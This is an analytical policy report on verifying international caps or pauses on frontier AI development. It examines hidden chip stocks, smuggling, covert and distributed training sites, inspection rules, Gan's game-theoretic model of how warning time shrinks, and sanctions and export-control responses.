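Outside researchers know who owns most of the world's AI chips but not where most of them are. Of the 20.2 million frontier chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count, researchers have traced 15.7 million to an owner. They have located only about 3 million, or 15 percent, in data centres, though they looked only for the largest data centres. Of the 4.5 million chips without a traced owner, 1.12 million are attributed to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies or to owners nobody has identified. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

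Sales records are weak evidence of where chips end up when the buyer passes them on. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, in breach of American export controls. Its median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total computing power. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000.

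In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) traced restricted Nvidia chips to China through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia. She also examined who owned a $4.6 billion chip importer that was already under American scrutiny. According to Ilie (2026), in *Cu mai mulți ani înainte de scandalul de spionaj de la Nvidia*, China's spy agency had been secretly helping Chinese companies get advanced chips for years before the details became public. Foreign intelligence services may have known sooner, but detection can take years when a government helps with the smuggling.

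Plan A is more optimistic. It estimates that the United States and China could together locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, using customer records from manufacturers such as Nvidia and TSMC, and then move them to sites that both can inspect. Governments could demand records that outside researchers never see, so this estimate doesn't contradict the 15 percent found so far. Smuggling is a bigger problem for the estimate. The median of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is about 3 percent of the 20.2 million chips, twice the share that Plan A expects to miss. An honest government would declare its smuggled chips when it joined, but a dishonest one would choose those chips to hold back, because foreign governments are least likely to know where they are.

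If inspectors controlled all new chip production, they would need to search for hidden chips only once, at the start. After that, the hidden stock could not grow, and its owner would struggle to replace any chips that failed. But a state could prepare a covert site before signing. Plan A's supplement on covert projects considers a competent Chinese effort that begins diverting chips a year before the deal. It estimates, with 80 percent confidence, that China could get between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The site would be ready on the day the cap took effect, and other states would lose the 4 to 12 months of warning that construction might have given them.

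### Would a secret project be slow?

In Plan A's scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents when the world has roughly 200 million, about half of them used for AI research. The supplement gives a higher median, 1.5 million, before allowing for detection. Plan A predicts that the project will be slow because it has about one two-hundredth of the computing power that open research would otherwise use.

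*Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) gives the team's best guess that cutting compute to a tenth makes AI-driven progress 6 times slower, with an 80 percent range of 3.5 to 8 times. If each further tenfold cut had the same effect, the covert project would be about 60 times slower (6^2.3), with a range of roughly 18 to 120. It would then need about 15 years to make the progress that takes three months at full speed. Astral Codex Ten reports a similar estimate from the team, that a project with the missing 1.5 percent of chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

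This estimate is for reaching superintelligence. If models became dangerous near the 2026 frontier, a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would not be slow to build one, because it could train a model with 10^27 FLOP in 58 days.

Critics of Plan A worry most about better algorithms. With all research public, a secret project would learn of each advance immediately, and Plan A accepts that published advances could not be taken back. It proposes that open progress come mainly from more chips, which a secret project cannot copy, and that new algorithms be limited. Critics reply that the project could rediscover whatever the deal bans. One commenter notes that if a human brain is equivalent to 10^15 operations a second, 1.5 million H100-equivalents are at least as fast as 1.5 million brains in raw operations. That doesn't show that anyone is close to using the hardware so well, but it does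 mean that a shortage of chips doesn't guarantee safety.

Another commenter replies that a secret superintelligence would still need robots, factories and weapons to overpower other countries, and that these would be visible. By then the cap would already have failed. Larsen writes that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain. The decade is best read as a guess that depends on methods improving slowly, so an agreement shouldn't count on it as warning time.

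### Training spread over many small sites

A violator could also avoid large buildings. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues leaves groups of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored, and MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes how someone could exploit this. The violator would place small groups of chips in many buildings, have each train on a different part of the data, and combine the results over the internet. The draft already forbids linking chips in this way, but if inspectors found one group, its owner could deny that it was linked to the others.

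The draft had assumed that slow connections would prevent this. It treated chips as a single cluster if the connections between them carried more than 25 gigabits a second, which is faster than almost any internet connection outside a data centre. MIRI's researcher then reviewed experiments with slower connections and built a simulator to predict how well larger networks would train.

As a result, MIRI added a limit on memory. A group now needs monitoring if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. The limit allows fewer chips at each site, so a violator would need five times as many sites and would pay nearly twice as much for a frontier-scale run.

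A network of 100,000 H100-equivalents, with 16 at each site, would need 6,250 sites. Five times that number is more than 31,000, in line with MIRI's figure of tens of thousands. Technicians would have to visit every site, and any technician might reveal the operation. MIRI's treaty would therefore reward and protect people who report secret operations.

The project is more likely to be reported if more people know about it. Suppose each person who knows enough to report it has a 0.1 percent chance of doing so in a given year, independently of the others. With 100 people, the chance of at least one report within a year is about 10 percent. With 1,000 it is 63 percent, and with 5,000 it is over 99 percent.

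Real insiders are not independent, because a government can choose loyal people, watch them and threaten their families. It can also keep technicians from learning what the machines are for. For this reason, Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective whistleblower programmes would be, although they need no new technology and could start soon. Whistleblowers are therefore a strong check on a network with thousands of sites, but a much weaker one on a single secret site with a few hundred carefully chosen staff.

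MIRI also relies on challenge inspections, which the United States or China could request at random or at a site they suspect. Inspectors might find data connections leading from one group of chips to the rest, although a violator could disguise the traffic. MIRI concludes that such a network would be very unlikely to stay secret. That seems right for tens of thousands of sites, but it leaves open whether anyone would report the network before the run finished.

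### Confirming the violation

The first sign of a secret project will usually be ambiguous. A satellite image might show new cooling towers, or an informant might report a delivery of chips, but each has innocent explanations. The owner of an AI site can also wipe the chips or drive them away, whereas uranium leaves traces that inspectors can find years later.

The wording of the agreement can make confirmation much easier. If it only limits training runs, inspectors have to show what the chips were doing, and the violator may have deleted the records. If it also requires every large group of chips to be registered, finding an unregistered group is enough to confirm a violation, whatever the chips were computing. A hardware rule like this is therefore valuable even to governments that care only about training.

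Other rules will leave room for honest disagreement. Dean and Larsen need a separate supplement to explain which research counts as improving AI capabilities. A company could describe the same experiment as safety testing or as a step towards a stronger model. The dispute over Iran's IR-5 centrifuge was of this kind, and there are many more such cases in AI research.

Much of the evidence about hidden sites would come from intelligence agencies, which may refuse to reveal an agent or an intercepted message. Baker and colleagues list this as a weakness of national intelligence because it makes the evidence harder for third parties to verify. Challenge inspections partly solve this problem. The accusing state has to name a site but doesn't have to say how it learned of it, and other governments can then rely on what the inspectors find. The request also warns the violator, so an inspection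 works only if the inspectors get access quickly.

A government could delay confirmation indefinitely by refusing access. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, and that other states could presume the government was hiding something worse. Those states would then need no further proof, although governments also refuse inspections to protect military or commercial secrets.

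False alarms would also use up time. If monitors screened 1,000 large industrial sites, one of which contained a secret cluster, and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the others, they would have about 50 false alarms. Inspectors who could visit 10 sites a month would need five months to clear them all. Among 20,000 smaller sites, the same error rate would produce 1,000 false alarms, too many for inspectors to visit in time. Monitors could demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but they would then notice real violations later. Repeated false accusations would also make governments slower to believe the next one.

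The table compares the delays in three cases where the violator wants to complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP. The breakout times are estimates based on current numbers of chips, while the times to detect and confirm are assumptions. The disguised run takes three and a half months on a quarter of Colossus 2, plus a month of testing. The hidden project copies a known recipe and would take 15 to 23 months, including construction, so the table uses the midpoint.

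| Case | Breakout time (estimate) | Detection delay (assumption) | Warning time (result) | Time to confirm (assumption) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A government openly takes over the declared data centres of the five leading American developers | 2 months | less than 1 week | about 8 weeks | a few days |
| An operator disguises a run on a quarter of a declared site the size of Colossus 2 | 4.5 months | 1 to 4 weeks, if the monitoring tools work | 3.5 to 4 months | 2 to 6 weeks |
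| A state builds a hidden site with 100,000 H100-equivalents | 19 months | 6 to 18 months | 1 to 13 months | 1 to 3 months |

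## How warning time changes while a cap is in force

A cap that covers only training runs doesn't stop anyone from buying chips. Suppose a state holds 80,000 H100-equivalents when such a cap takes effect, enough to complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in about a year. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. If this state's stock grew at the same rate, the run would take about four months after one year of the cap and about six weeks after two. Other governments would have lost most of their warning while the cap was still in force, without the state breaking any rule. Iran's breakout time, by contrast, was due to shrink as the nuclear deal's limits expired.

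Gan models this problem for a pause agreed between two countries, with the follower six months behind the leader. The model gives a date after which the two countries would no longer find the agreement worth keeping. Gan chose many of the inputs for illustration, so the date is not a forecast.

### Why a halted leader stays ahead for a year

The follower in Gan's model does its own research and also absorbs what the leader already knows, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes a fixed share (δ) of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the gap narrows. If own research covers a fixed distance each month and the leader halts, the time the follower needs to draw level is

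catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ, where u = δ × gap ÷ own research per month

Suppose the gap is 100 points. A six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time then require u to be about 3.9. The follower starts by absorbing about 13 points a month and discovering between 3 and 4 on its own. That pace would close the gap in six months, but the follower gains only 10 points a month once the gap is down to 50, and fewer than 5 once it is down to 10. Catching up takes 12 months in all because the follower has to cover most of the last stretch through its own slow research.

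Gan took the 12-month catch-up time from forecasters as an input to the model and chose a rate of diffusion to fit it. The same forecasters estimated the lead at four to eight months. With the catch-up time held at 12 months, diffusion would supply 94 percent of the follower's early progress at one end of that range and 58 percent at the other.

During an agreed pause, both countries stop improving their models, so the gap stays the same, but they keep accumulating chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that the pace of research rises with the square root of compute, so the follower's own research would be twice as fast after a year. A secret programme that starts later would therefore close the same gap in less time.

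The next table gives Gan's catch-up times. The last column shows the time left after subtracting illustrative delays of 4 months for detection, 1 month for confirmation and 1 month for a decision.

| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Usable time after 6 months of delays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 6.0 months |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 4.3 months |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 2.6 months |
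| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.1 months |
| 24 | 5.7 months | none |

The catch-up time roughly halves in two years, but the usable time falls to zero. A monitoring system that needed ten months to find a secret programme would be fast enough at the start of the pause. A year later, it would find the programme only after the follower had caught up.

Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, or quadruples each year, but it may grow more slowly. OpenAI's computing power has grown about that fast, according to Epoch AI, but the world's stock has only tripled each year. In the simple formula, fourfold growth cuts the catch-up time to 8.2 months after one year and 5.1 after two, while threefold growth cuts it to 8.9 and 6.3. A pause might also slow growth by discouraging companies from buying chips they could not use for research. The catch-up time would still shrink, though more slowly, unless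 compute stopped growing.

### When both countries would keep the agreement

To find out whether the two countries would keep pausing, Gan gives each possible outcome a payoff. Surviving is worth 1 and sole control of the technology is worth another 4, which the countries share equally unless one cheats successfully. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2.

| Outcome for one country | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff |
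|---|---|---|
| It cheats and the other does not respond | 20% | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 10% | 2.5 |
| Both race | 40% | 1.0 |
| It keeps pausing while the other cheats | 20% | 0.6 |

For example, when both pause, the payoff is a 90 percent chance of getting 3 (survival plus half of the control), minus the cost of 0.2.

A country does best by cheating if nobody responds. If the other country finds out in time, it restarts its own programme, and both end up in a race worth 1.0 to each. Let p be the chance of timely discovery. Pausing is at least as good as cheating if

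p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5, which means p ≥ 0.32

Inspectors therefore need only a 32 percent chance of catching a violator in time. Gan describes monitoring by m, the average number of times a month that it would expose a secret programme. The chance of exposing the programme within w months is 1 − e^(−m × w), which reaches 32 percent when m × w is 0.383. A 12-month window requires only 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average, though a shorter window requires more frequent findings.

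Monitoring costs money, and neither country will pay more for it than it gains by pausing instead of racing, which is 1.5. Gan sets the price at 27 for each finding a month. The most the countries will buy is therefore 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.056 findings a month. They can keep the agreement only if the monitoring they need does not exceed the monitoring they will pay for:

0.383 ÷ window ≤ 1.5 ÷ 27, which means window ≥ 6.9 months

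This 6.9 months is the critical window. The follower's catch-up time falls below it 18.9 months into the pause. At month 18, pausing is worth 1.04 to each country after monitoring costs, slightly more than the 1.0 from a race. At month 24, it is worth only 0.70. Inspectors could still deter cheating at month 24, but both countries would refuse to pay for them.

Gan's window is the catch-up time minus the time needed to restart. It still includes the time spent on detection, so the usable time is shorter. In the model, a discovery on the last day of the window counts as timely, and every discovery is a truthful public finding that nobody has to confirm or debate. If confirming a discovery and deciding how to respond take two months together, and those months are added to the restart time, the last month in which both countries would keep pausing moves from 18.9 to 10.9.

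The date is just as sensitive to other inputs.

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which both would keep pausing |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Diffusion supplies 61% of the follower's early progress instead of 81% | 8.0 |
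| Diffusion supplies 41% | 2.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind | never |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month head start is decisive | 12.4 |

This version of the model runs to month 31.8. After that, a secret programme could no longer catch up before the pause is due to end at month 36.

Near-equal rivals have less time because a follower that relies on its own research does not slow down as it closes the gap. Its research also speeds up as it adds chips. If it has as much compute as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At Gan's price, the two countries would never sign. At half the price, the critical window falls to about 3.4 months and an agreement could begin. If neither country is ahead, a secret programme takes the lead on its first day, so other governments have time to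 respond only if the violator needs a long head start to do damage. In the model, an agreement between equals cannot begin if a six-month head start is enough to do damage.

The follower in Gan's main example is probably too weak to represent China. It is as far behind as China, whose models trail American ones by about seven months, according to Finke. But its own research moves only as fast as it would with 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. Epoch AI's estimates of smuggling imply that China has roughly 2 million H100-equivalents, about a third of what the five leading American developers use. If Chinese researchers used their chips as productively as American ones, Gan's square-root rule would put their pace at a little under 60 percent of the leader's. That pace falls between two cases, one in which the agreement lasts two and a half months and one in which it never starts.

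### How much weight the date can bear

Gan writes that the values given to survival and control are not based on evidence, and that the other payoffs are illustrative too. These numbers matter because the whole agreement depends on the threat to restart, and restarting has to be worthwhile for the country that makes the threat. It is worthwhile in the main example, where the payoff is 1.0 for racing and 0.6 for waiting.

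The example assumes a 40 percent chance of catastrophe in a race, but the takeoff scenario behind the model implies 80 percent. At 80 percent, a leader that discovers cheating would rather keep waiting than join a race that will probably kill everyone. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, and after 6.1 months the leader's threat to race becomes credible. The two countries can then keep the agreement for about four months, until month 10.4.

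A lower risk of catastrophe doesn't help much either. If a race carries a 28 percent chance of catastrophe, the threat to restart is credible from the first day, but a pause is worth less to both sides because it prevents less harm. At the original cost of monitoring, they would abandon the pause almost immediately. The threat to restart therefore works only when the danger is large enough to justify a pause but small enough that a government would still choose to race.

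The 32 percent chance of detection is another weak point. It makes cheating unattractive on average, but a country that cheats anyway succeeds about two times in three. The governments in Gan's model weigh only the average outcome. A real government might gamble if it thought it was losing, and its rival would want better protection than 32 percent. Cutting the chance of successful cheating to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring. Even at the start of the pause, when the window is longest, the most monitoring the two countries will pay for gives them a 49 percent chance of catching a violator in time.

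The model also allows only one response, resuming development, and leaves out sanctions, sabotage and military force. If a response left the violator worse off than a race would, the chance of detection needed would be lower. If getting caught were worth 0 to the violator instead of 1.0, a 22 percent chance of detection would be enough.

Gan counts the leader as having lost its position once the follower passes the frozen frontier. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause passes it, but then slows down because it has nobody left to learn from. The leader restarts on schedule and, at month 39.6, is still the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Cheating helps the follower only if the temporary lead is useful in itself, for example for attacking the other side's computers.

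The decline in warning time is better supported than the date. In every variation Gan tries in which a violator needs any time, it needs less after two years than at the start.

### The "dry tinder" argument against Plan A

In July 2026, Forethought made a related argument against the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which restrains software from about 2030 while companies go on building data centres. It argued that if the deal collapsed, an intelligence explosion would have far more hardware to run on than if nobody had signed it.

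The plan projects that compute will grow by a factor of about 5 a year from 2030 to 2033, or roughly 100-fold over the three years. It projects growth by another factor of 5 in the following year and then by between 1.3 and 2 a year until 2040, which is roughly another 100-fold between 2033 and 2040. If each tenfold increase in compute makes a takeoff five times as fast, the takeoff would be 25 times as fast by 2033, after two such increases, and about 600 times as fast by 2040, after four. A takeoff that would have lasted a year in 2030 would last two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

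These results depend heavily on how much each tenfold increase in compute speeds up research. The table compares the fivefold figure with two alternatives. Gan's square-root rule gives a speedup of about threefold. Larsen expects a tenfold cut in compute to slow research sixfold, and the table assumes that a tenfold increase would speed it up by the same factor.

| Speed-up from ten times the compute | One-year takeoff with 100 times the compute | With 10,000 times the compute |
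|---|---|---|
| 3.2 (Gan) | 5 weeks | just under 4 days |
| 5 (Forethought) | 2 weeks | 14 hours |
| 6 (Larsen) | 10 days | 7 hours |

None of these rates has been measured, and nobody has seen how AI research responds to a 10,000-fold increase in compute. The choice between them matters most in the early 2030s. If inspectors needed two weeks to notice a violation, a five-week takeoff would leave other governments three weeks to act, but a two-week takeoff would leave them no time. By 2040 the choice hardly matters, because even under Gan's rule the takeoff would probably finish before anybody had confirmed it.

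Forethought adds that the number of possible violators would grow as more companies and countries acquired enough chips. A government that thought a rival might reach superintelligence within a week would be tempted to move first. Plan A's safeguard is mutually assured compute destruction, but Forethought doubts it could work in time if detection took several days.

How much harm the extra chips do depends on what would have happened without the deal. If an uncontrolled takeoff is already 99 percent likely to cause human extinction, a faster one can't make matters much worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented a rapid takeoff, and the risk of extinction was 10 percent, Plan A could create the danger it was meant to prevent. Forethought is still broadly sympathetic to the plan because it thinks somebody will have to slow AI down at some point.

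Its argument is stronger for the years before 2034 than for the five-year pause that Plan A schedules from 2035. At the slower growth projected for those later years, compute would take nearly five years to grow as much as it does in Gan's first 18.9 months. On that measure alone, the window would stay open for most of the pause. But Gan's agreements end soonest under the conditions Plan A would create, with the United States and China much more alike. All research would be public, and by 2040 China would have 20 percent of the world's compute and the United States 35 percent.

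### Slowing the loss of time, and what it costs

**Capping chip production** removes the only reason catch-up time shrinks during a pause in Gan's model, which is growth in compute. A complete freeze would keep catch-up time at its starting level. Larsen considers Forethought's criticism worth exploring in a version of Plan A that limits compute instead of algorithms, and thinks such a version would be easier to enforce.

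A freeze can only preserve the warning time that already exists. The chips that the five leading American developers already use could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about five days if somebody managed to link them all. Governments that wanted more time than that would have to dismantle data centres or split them up. Dean and Larsen's proposal for reallocating compute has the same weakness. They estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay a takeoff by about a year, mostly by moving chips from research to serving customers, but a violator could move the chips back. Dean and Larsen want governments to use the year to set up something more durable.

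A freeze would deprive customers and safety researchers of computing power, and chip makers would fight it. Hidden chips would also matter more, because a secret cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents is around half a percent of the world's present stock but would be a negligible share of a stock a hundred times larger. China would have less reason to sign. Astral Codex Ten suggests that China might accept Plan A because an enforced tie is better than losing the race, whereas a freeze at today's levels would lock in the American lead.

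Forethought's alternative is to let software advance while hardware stands still. Its main argument is that this choice is easier to reverse. Governments that hold back hardware first can build more if they need it, but those that build it first and then find they cannot monitor it have to destroy very expensive data centres and factories.

Some of a cap's drawbacks are safety risks. Developers with plenty of chips can use large models that reason in ordinary words, which people can read and check. If chips were scarce, they would look for more efficient models that may reason in internal numbers nobody can follow. Better software also leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do.

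Forethought suggests tightening security and favoring methods that, like the Transformer, help most in large training runs, since a small secret project would gain less from them.

Better software methods also shorten breakout time, even when the number of chips is fixed. Forethought's alternative therefore protects warning time only if governments slow software progress to well below its present pace, and that pace is harder to measure than the number of chips.

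A government that seizes its own data centres gains more from new chips, while a secret project gains more from new methods. Seizing data centres is by far the faster route on current numbers, so restraining hardware first seems the better choice, as long as research is limited too. Forethought leans towards this view but isn't sure.

**Tightening the limits over time** would hold the breakout time steady as methods improve. In the opening example, a state with 80,000 H100-equivalents needed a year to train a dangerous model. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 a year, the state would have to cut its holdings to about 27,000 after one year and 9,000 after two to keep the breakout time at a year. Few governments would give up two-thirds of their chips every year. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 10 a year, the state could keep only 800 after two years.

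The two countries could tighten inspections instead. In Gan's example, inspectors' chance of exposing cheating in any given month would have to rise by about 70 percent by month 18 and double by month 24. Both countries would have to pay for this and accept more intrusion.

Someone also has to decide how the limits change. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review of the AI Futures Project's scenario, objects that Plan A has no procedure for deciding what to allow. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for models to learn on the job, American regulators want to ban it, and the two presidents shout at each other until they agree. A member of the project replied that the team had debated how much structure to propose and would welcome a better idea. The objection is serious for any limit that governments must revise every year, because each revision gives a reluctant government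 a chance to stall.

**Keeping discoveries secret** would lengthen the catch-up time by slowing diffusion. Gan finds that halving the rate of diffusion raises the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity raises it only to 13.3. But secrecy conflicts with Plan A, which relies on public research so that each side can see what the other is doing.

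**Matched safety research** makes governments willing to accept less warning time. Gan supposes that both countries agree to do as much safety research as the leader does, and that inspectors check it. In the simulation, this cuts the risk of catastrophe under a 36-month pause by about a third, from 2.3 to 1.6 percent. If the risk in the main example falls by the same proportion, pausing is worth 2.6 instead of 2.5. Cheating becomes less tempting and both countries will pay more for monitoring, so the critical window falls from 6.9 to 5.4 months and the agreement lasts until month 25.5.

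The follower could catch up just as quickly, so nobody gains any warning time. The benefit also disappears if checking the safety work raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27 percent. That could happen because inspectors may find it hard to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable.

**A planned end** removes the most dangerous years. Near the end of a pause, a country gains little by cheating, because its rival will restart before the cheater can catch up. But an earlier end leaves less time for safety research. In Gan's simulation, the risk of catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race, 27 percent after a 12-month pause, 7 percent after 24 months and 2.3 percent after 36. These figures assume that the first country to finish also makes the other's AI safe. Without that assumption, the risk after a 24-month pause is 79 percent.

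A cap need not end suddenly. Under Plan A, the two countries raise the permitted level of capability together, so they use some of the new chips openly instead of leaving all that capacity to a violator. Finke also proposes raising a compute limit in steps, as preparations for more capable AI improve. He recommends a first term of five years, while a new organisation works out the conditions for raising the limit. If governments could not agree on them, they would either extend the term by two years or let the agreement end.

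There is little precedent for specifying what a treaty must achieve before it ends. Finke examined eight treaties on weapons and the environment and found none that did so. Five years is much longer than any agreement lasts in Gan's main example, so his proposal would also need a cap on hardware or much cheaper monitoring.

Another problem with a fixed end date is that companies that expected the agreement to lapse could spend its last months preparing to expand, just as critics feared that Iran would wait for its limits to end. Finke notes that governments might have to restrict those preparations too, which would make the agreement harder to enforce.

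## Diplomatic and economic responses, and resuming development

A government that suspects a violation can start most non-military responses within days, but few of them would slow a training run already under way. Protests and sanctions work only if they persuade the violator to stop, and export controls mainly reduce the number of chips it will have next year. The run loses computing power only if inspectors get its chips switched off, or if the violator was renting some of them from abroad and the provider cuts off access.

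### Asking for an explanation

Governments usually begin in private, because a private message needs no one else's agreement and can go out within hours. It also lets the accused government explain itself if it is innocent, or stop without public humiliation if it is guilty. The United States and China could use the channel for serious AI incidents that they agreed to open in September 2026. But a violator would learn from the message which site to clean up.

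Article XI of the treaty text by Scher and colleagues sets deadlines for this step. A party with a concern simultaneously notifies the suspected party, the treaty's director-general and its Executive Council. The suspected party has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and 5 days to explain. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which served as the model, allows 10 days, and the drafters think even 5 may be too slow for AI.

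A five-day wait for an answer hardly matters in a training run of 290 days, but it is a fifth of the 26 days that the Colossus 2 data centre would need for a run of 10^27 FLOP. A government that could perfectly link the chips of the five leading American developers would finish that run before its answer was due. Article XI could prevent this by requiring the suspected site to stop training until the other side has its answer. An innocent operator would lose little, because developers regularly save a model's progress and can continue from the last copy.

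### Sending inspectors

If the explanation is unconvincing, Article X allows a challenge inspection. The suspected country must open the site within 24 hours of the council's call, compared with up to 24 days under the Iran deal. Until the inspectors enter, officials from another party may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it. That would make it hard to drive the chips away, but people inside could still erase the records.

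The longer delay could come before the 24 hours begin. The council has to approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory, which is where the other would most want to look. Article X also allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. At that rate, clearing the 50 false alarms in the earlier example would take two and a half years if they were all in the same country.

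The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule. If one government requests an inspection of another, it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council vote against it within 12 hours, so the suspected government can't stop it alone. But no government requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years, which suggests that governments hesitate to accuse each other even when the rules favor the accuser.

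### Establishing a violation in public

An inspection can confirm a violation but doesn't end it. Article XI allows the council, once it has found a violation, to demand more monitoring, require the violator to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend stronger measures. Giving up hardware would stop the run if the violator obeyed. The drafters hope their short deadlines will persuade governments to wait for a ruling before acting alone.

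*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that relies on a network of national AI safety institutes. Developers above a compute threshold would submit to audits of their models, security and management, and the network could order a pause if it judged the risk unacceptable. Such an order might stop a company within a day if the company's government enforced it. If the government was behind the project, the order's force would depend on other countries.

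Plan A has detailed rules for monitoring and for destroying data centres, but few rules for responses between the two. A critical review of the AI Futures Project's scenario contrasts the plan with the World Trade Organization, whose dispute procedures let members settle quarrels without making every one a test of strength. The reviewer asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". A member of the project replied that open research and the threat of destruction would improve on the present situation, even if governments had to muddle through each dispute. That may be true, but muddling through will take governments longer than following a timetable.

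According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the project puts the chance that its deal would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48 percent. In several of the failures the project imagines, the monitoring works but leaders don't act on the findings.

A state can publicly accuse a violator without anyone's permission, and it usually has to do so before other countries will join in sanctions. But the accusation also exposes intelligence sources, makes it harder for the violator to back down, and gives the violator a reason to hurry because its activity is no longer secret.

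Emergency meetings can follow within hours if nobody disputes the facts. The UN Security Council condemned Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on the day it happened, August 2, 1990. The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 but did not report it to the Council until September 2026. An AI violation would probably look more like the Iranian case. An exchange below the review of Plan A points out that radar can show a missile launch, whereas the warning of a dangerous AI run might come from a panel of experts who disagree.

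### Sanctions

Sanctions can start quickly. Four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Security Council imposed a near-total trade embargo on Iraq. Conditions were very favorable, because none of the five permanent members vetoed the embargo and Iraq depended on oil exports that had to pass through pipelines and ports that others could close. But Iraqi forces were still in Kuwait more than five months later, when the American-led air campaign began on January 17, 1991.

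In 2022 governments imposed sanctions just as fast without the Security Council, where Russia vetoed a resolution the day after it invaded Ukraine. Within four days of the invasion, the United States, the European Union and their allies had agreed to cut several Russian banks off from the SWIFT payment-messaging system and had frozen much of the Russian central bank's foreign reserves. They could do this in days because officials had spent months preparing while Russian troops gathered at the border. The sanctions did not end the war, and Russia was still fighting three years later.

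North Korea, which held out longest, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a bomb in 2006 and has since built an arsenal under sanctions that MIRI calls "crippling". Scher and colleagues accept that the sanctions were not enough to stop it. Their Article XII still lists trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council as steps to try before force, except in emergencies.

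None of these sanctions reversed the targeted decision within a year. A government that thought it was months from a decisive lead in AI would have even more reason to hold out, since it could expect the lead to be worth more than the lost trade. Sanctions might work better as a threat, because a government still deciding whether to cheat can weigh them against a lead it may not win, while one in the middle of a training run has already accepted them.

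### Cutting off chips, equipment and cloud access

A few governments control the supply of AI chips and could stop new deliveries within days, but they would not all agree at once. Friedman notes that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have their own interests and would bargain over exemptions, security guarantees and access to technology.

Cutting off chip sales doesn't disable chips that are already installed, as American controls on China show. The United States restricted sales of its best AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia then designed the H800, a weaker chip for the Chinese market, and the government stopped sales of that too a year later. In December 2024, 14 months after the second ban, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model, which it had trained on 2,048 H800s. The controls did slow the growth of China's stock of chips, although smuggling made up for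 some of the loss.

MIRI expects that cutting off a violator's chip supply would work slowly, as its existing chips fail with use and it can't replace them. If a tenth of them failed each year, a 290-day training run would lengthen to only 303 days. Withholding chipmaking equipment takes even longer to matter, since it affects only chips not yet made.

Cloud access is different because the owner can cut off a customer at any moment. Governments can also write the rules quickly once they decide to. On November 15, 2026, the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), announced new limits on remote access to AI chips, which took effect four days later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence for advanced chips going to data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies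 headquartered in China. They also need one for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American buyers.

Deciding to impose a restriction can take much longer than issuing the rule. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, recounts the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. The Commerce Department reportedly delayed blacklisting Megaspeed for months, although Treasury Secretary Bessent and others wanted it to act. It blacklisted the company on November 23, after a scandal made the case public.

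Rhodium Group also estimates that if the United States enforced its rules on remote access and smuggling and withdrew licences for Nvidia's H200 chip, it would have 12 times the computing power available to Chinese firms in 2027, instead of 6 times. If the American stock stayed the same, this would halve the computing power available to Chinese firms, but only the loss of cloud access would be immediate. By 2030 the United States could have 17 times as much or 5 times as much, depending mostly on how many chips China makes itself, so a cut-off may soon be a much weaker threat.

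A violator would be unwise to do its forbidden training on a rival's cloud. Losing access to that cloud might still slow the training down, because ordinary businesses that had relied on it would need the violator's domestic chips, and the violator would have to choose between them and the secret run. MIRI suggests offering members access to shared computing clusters for approved work, which would give them a benefit that other members could withdraw within hours.

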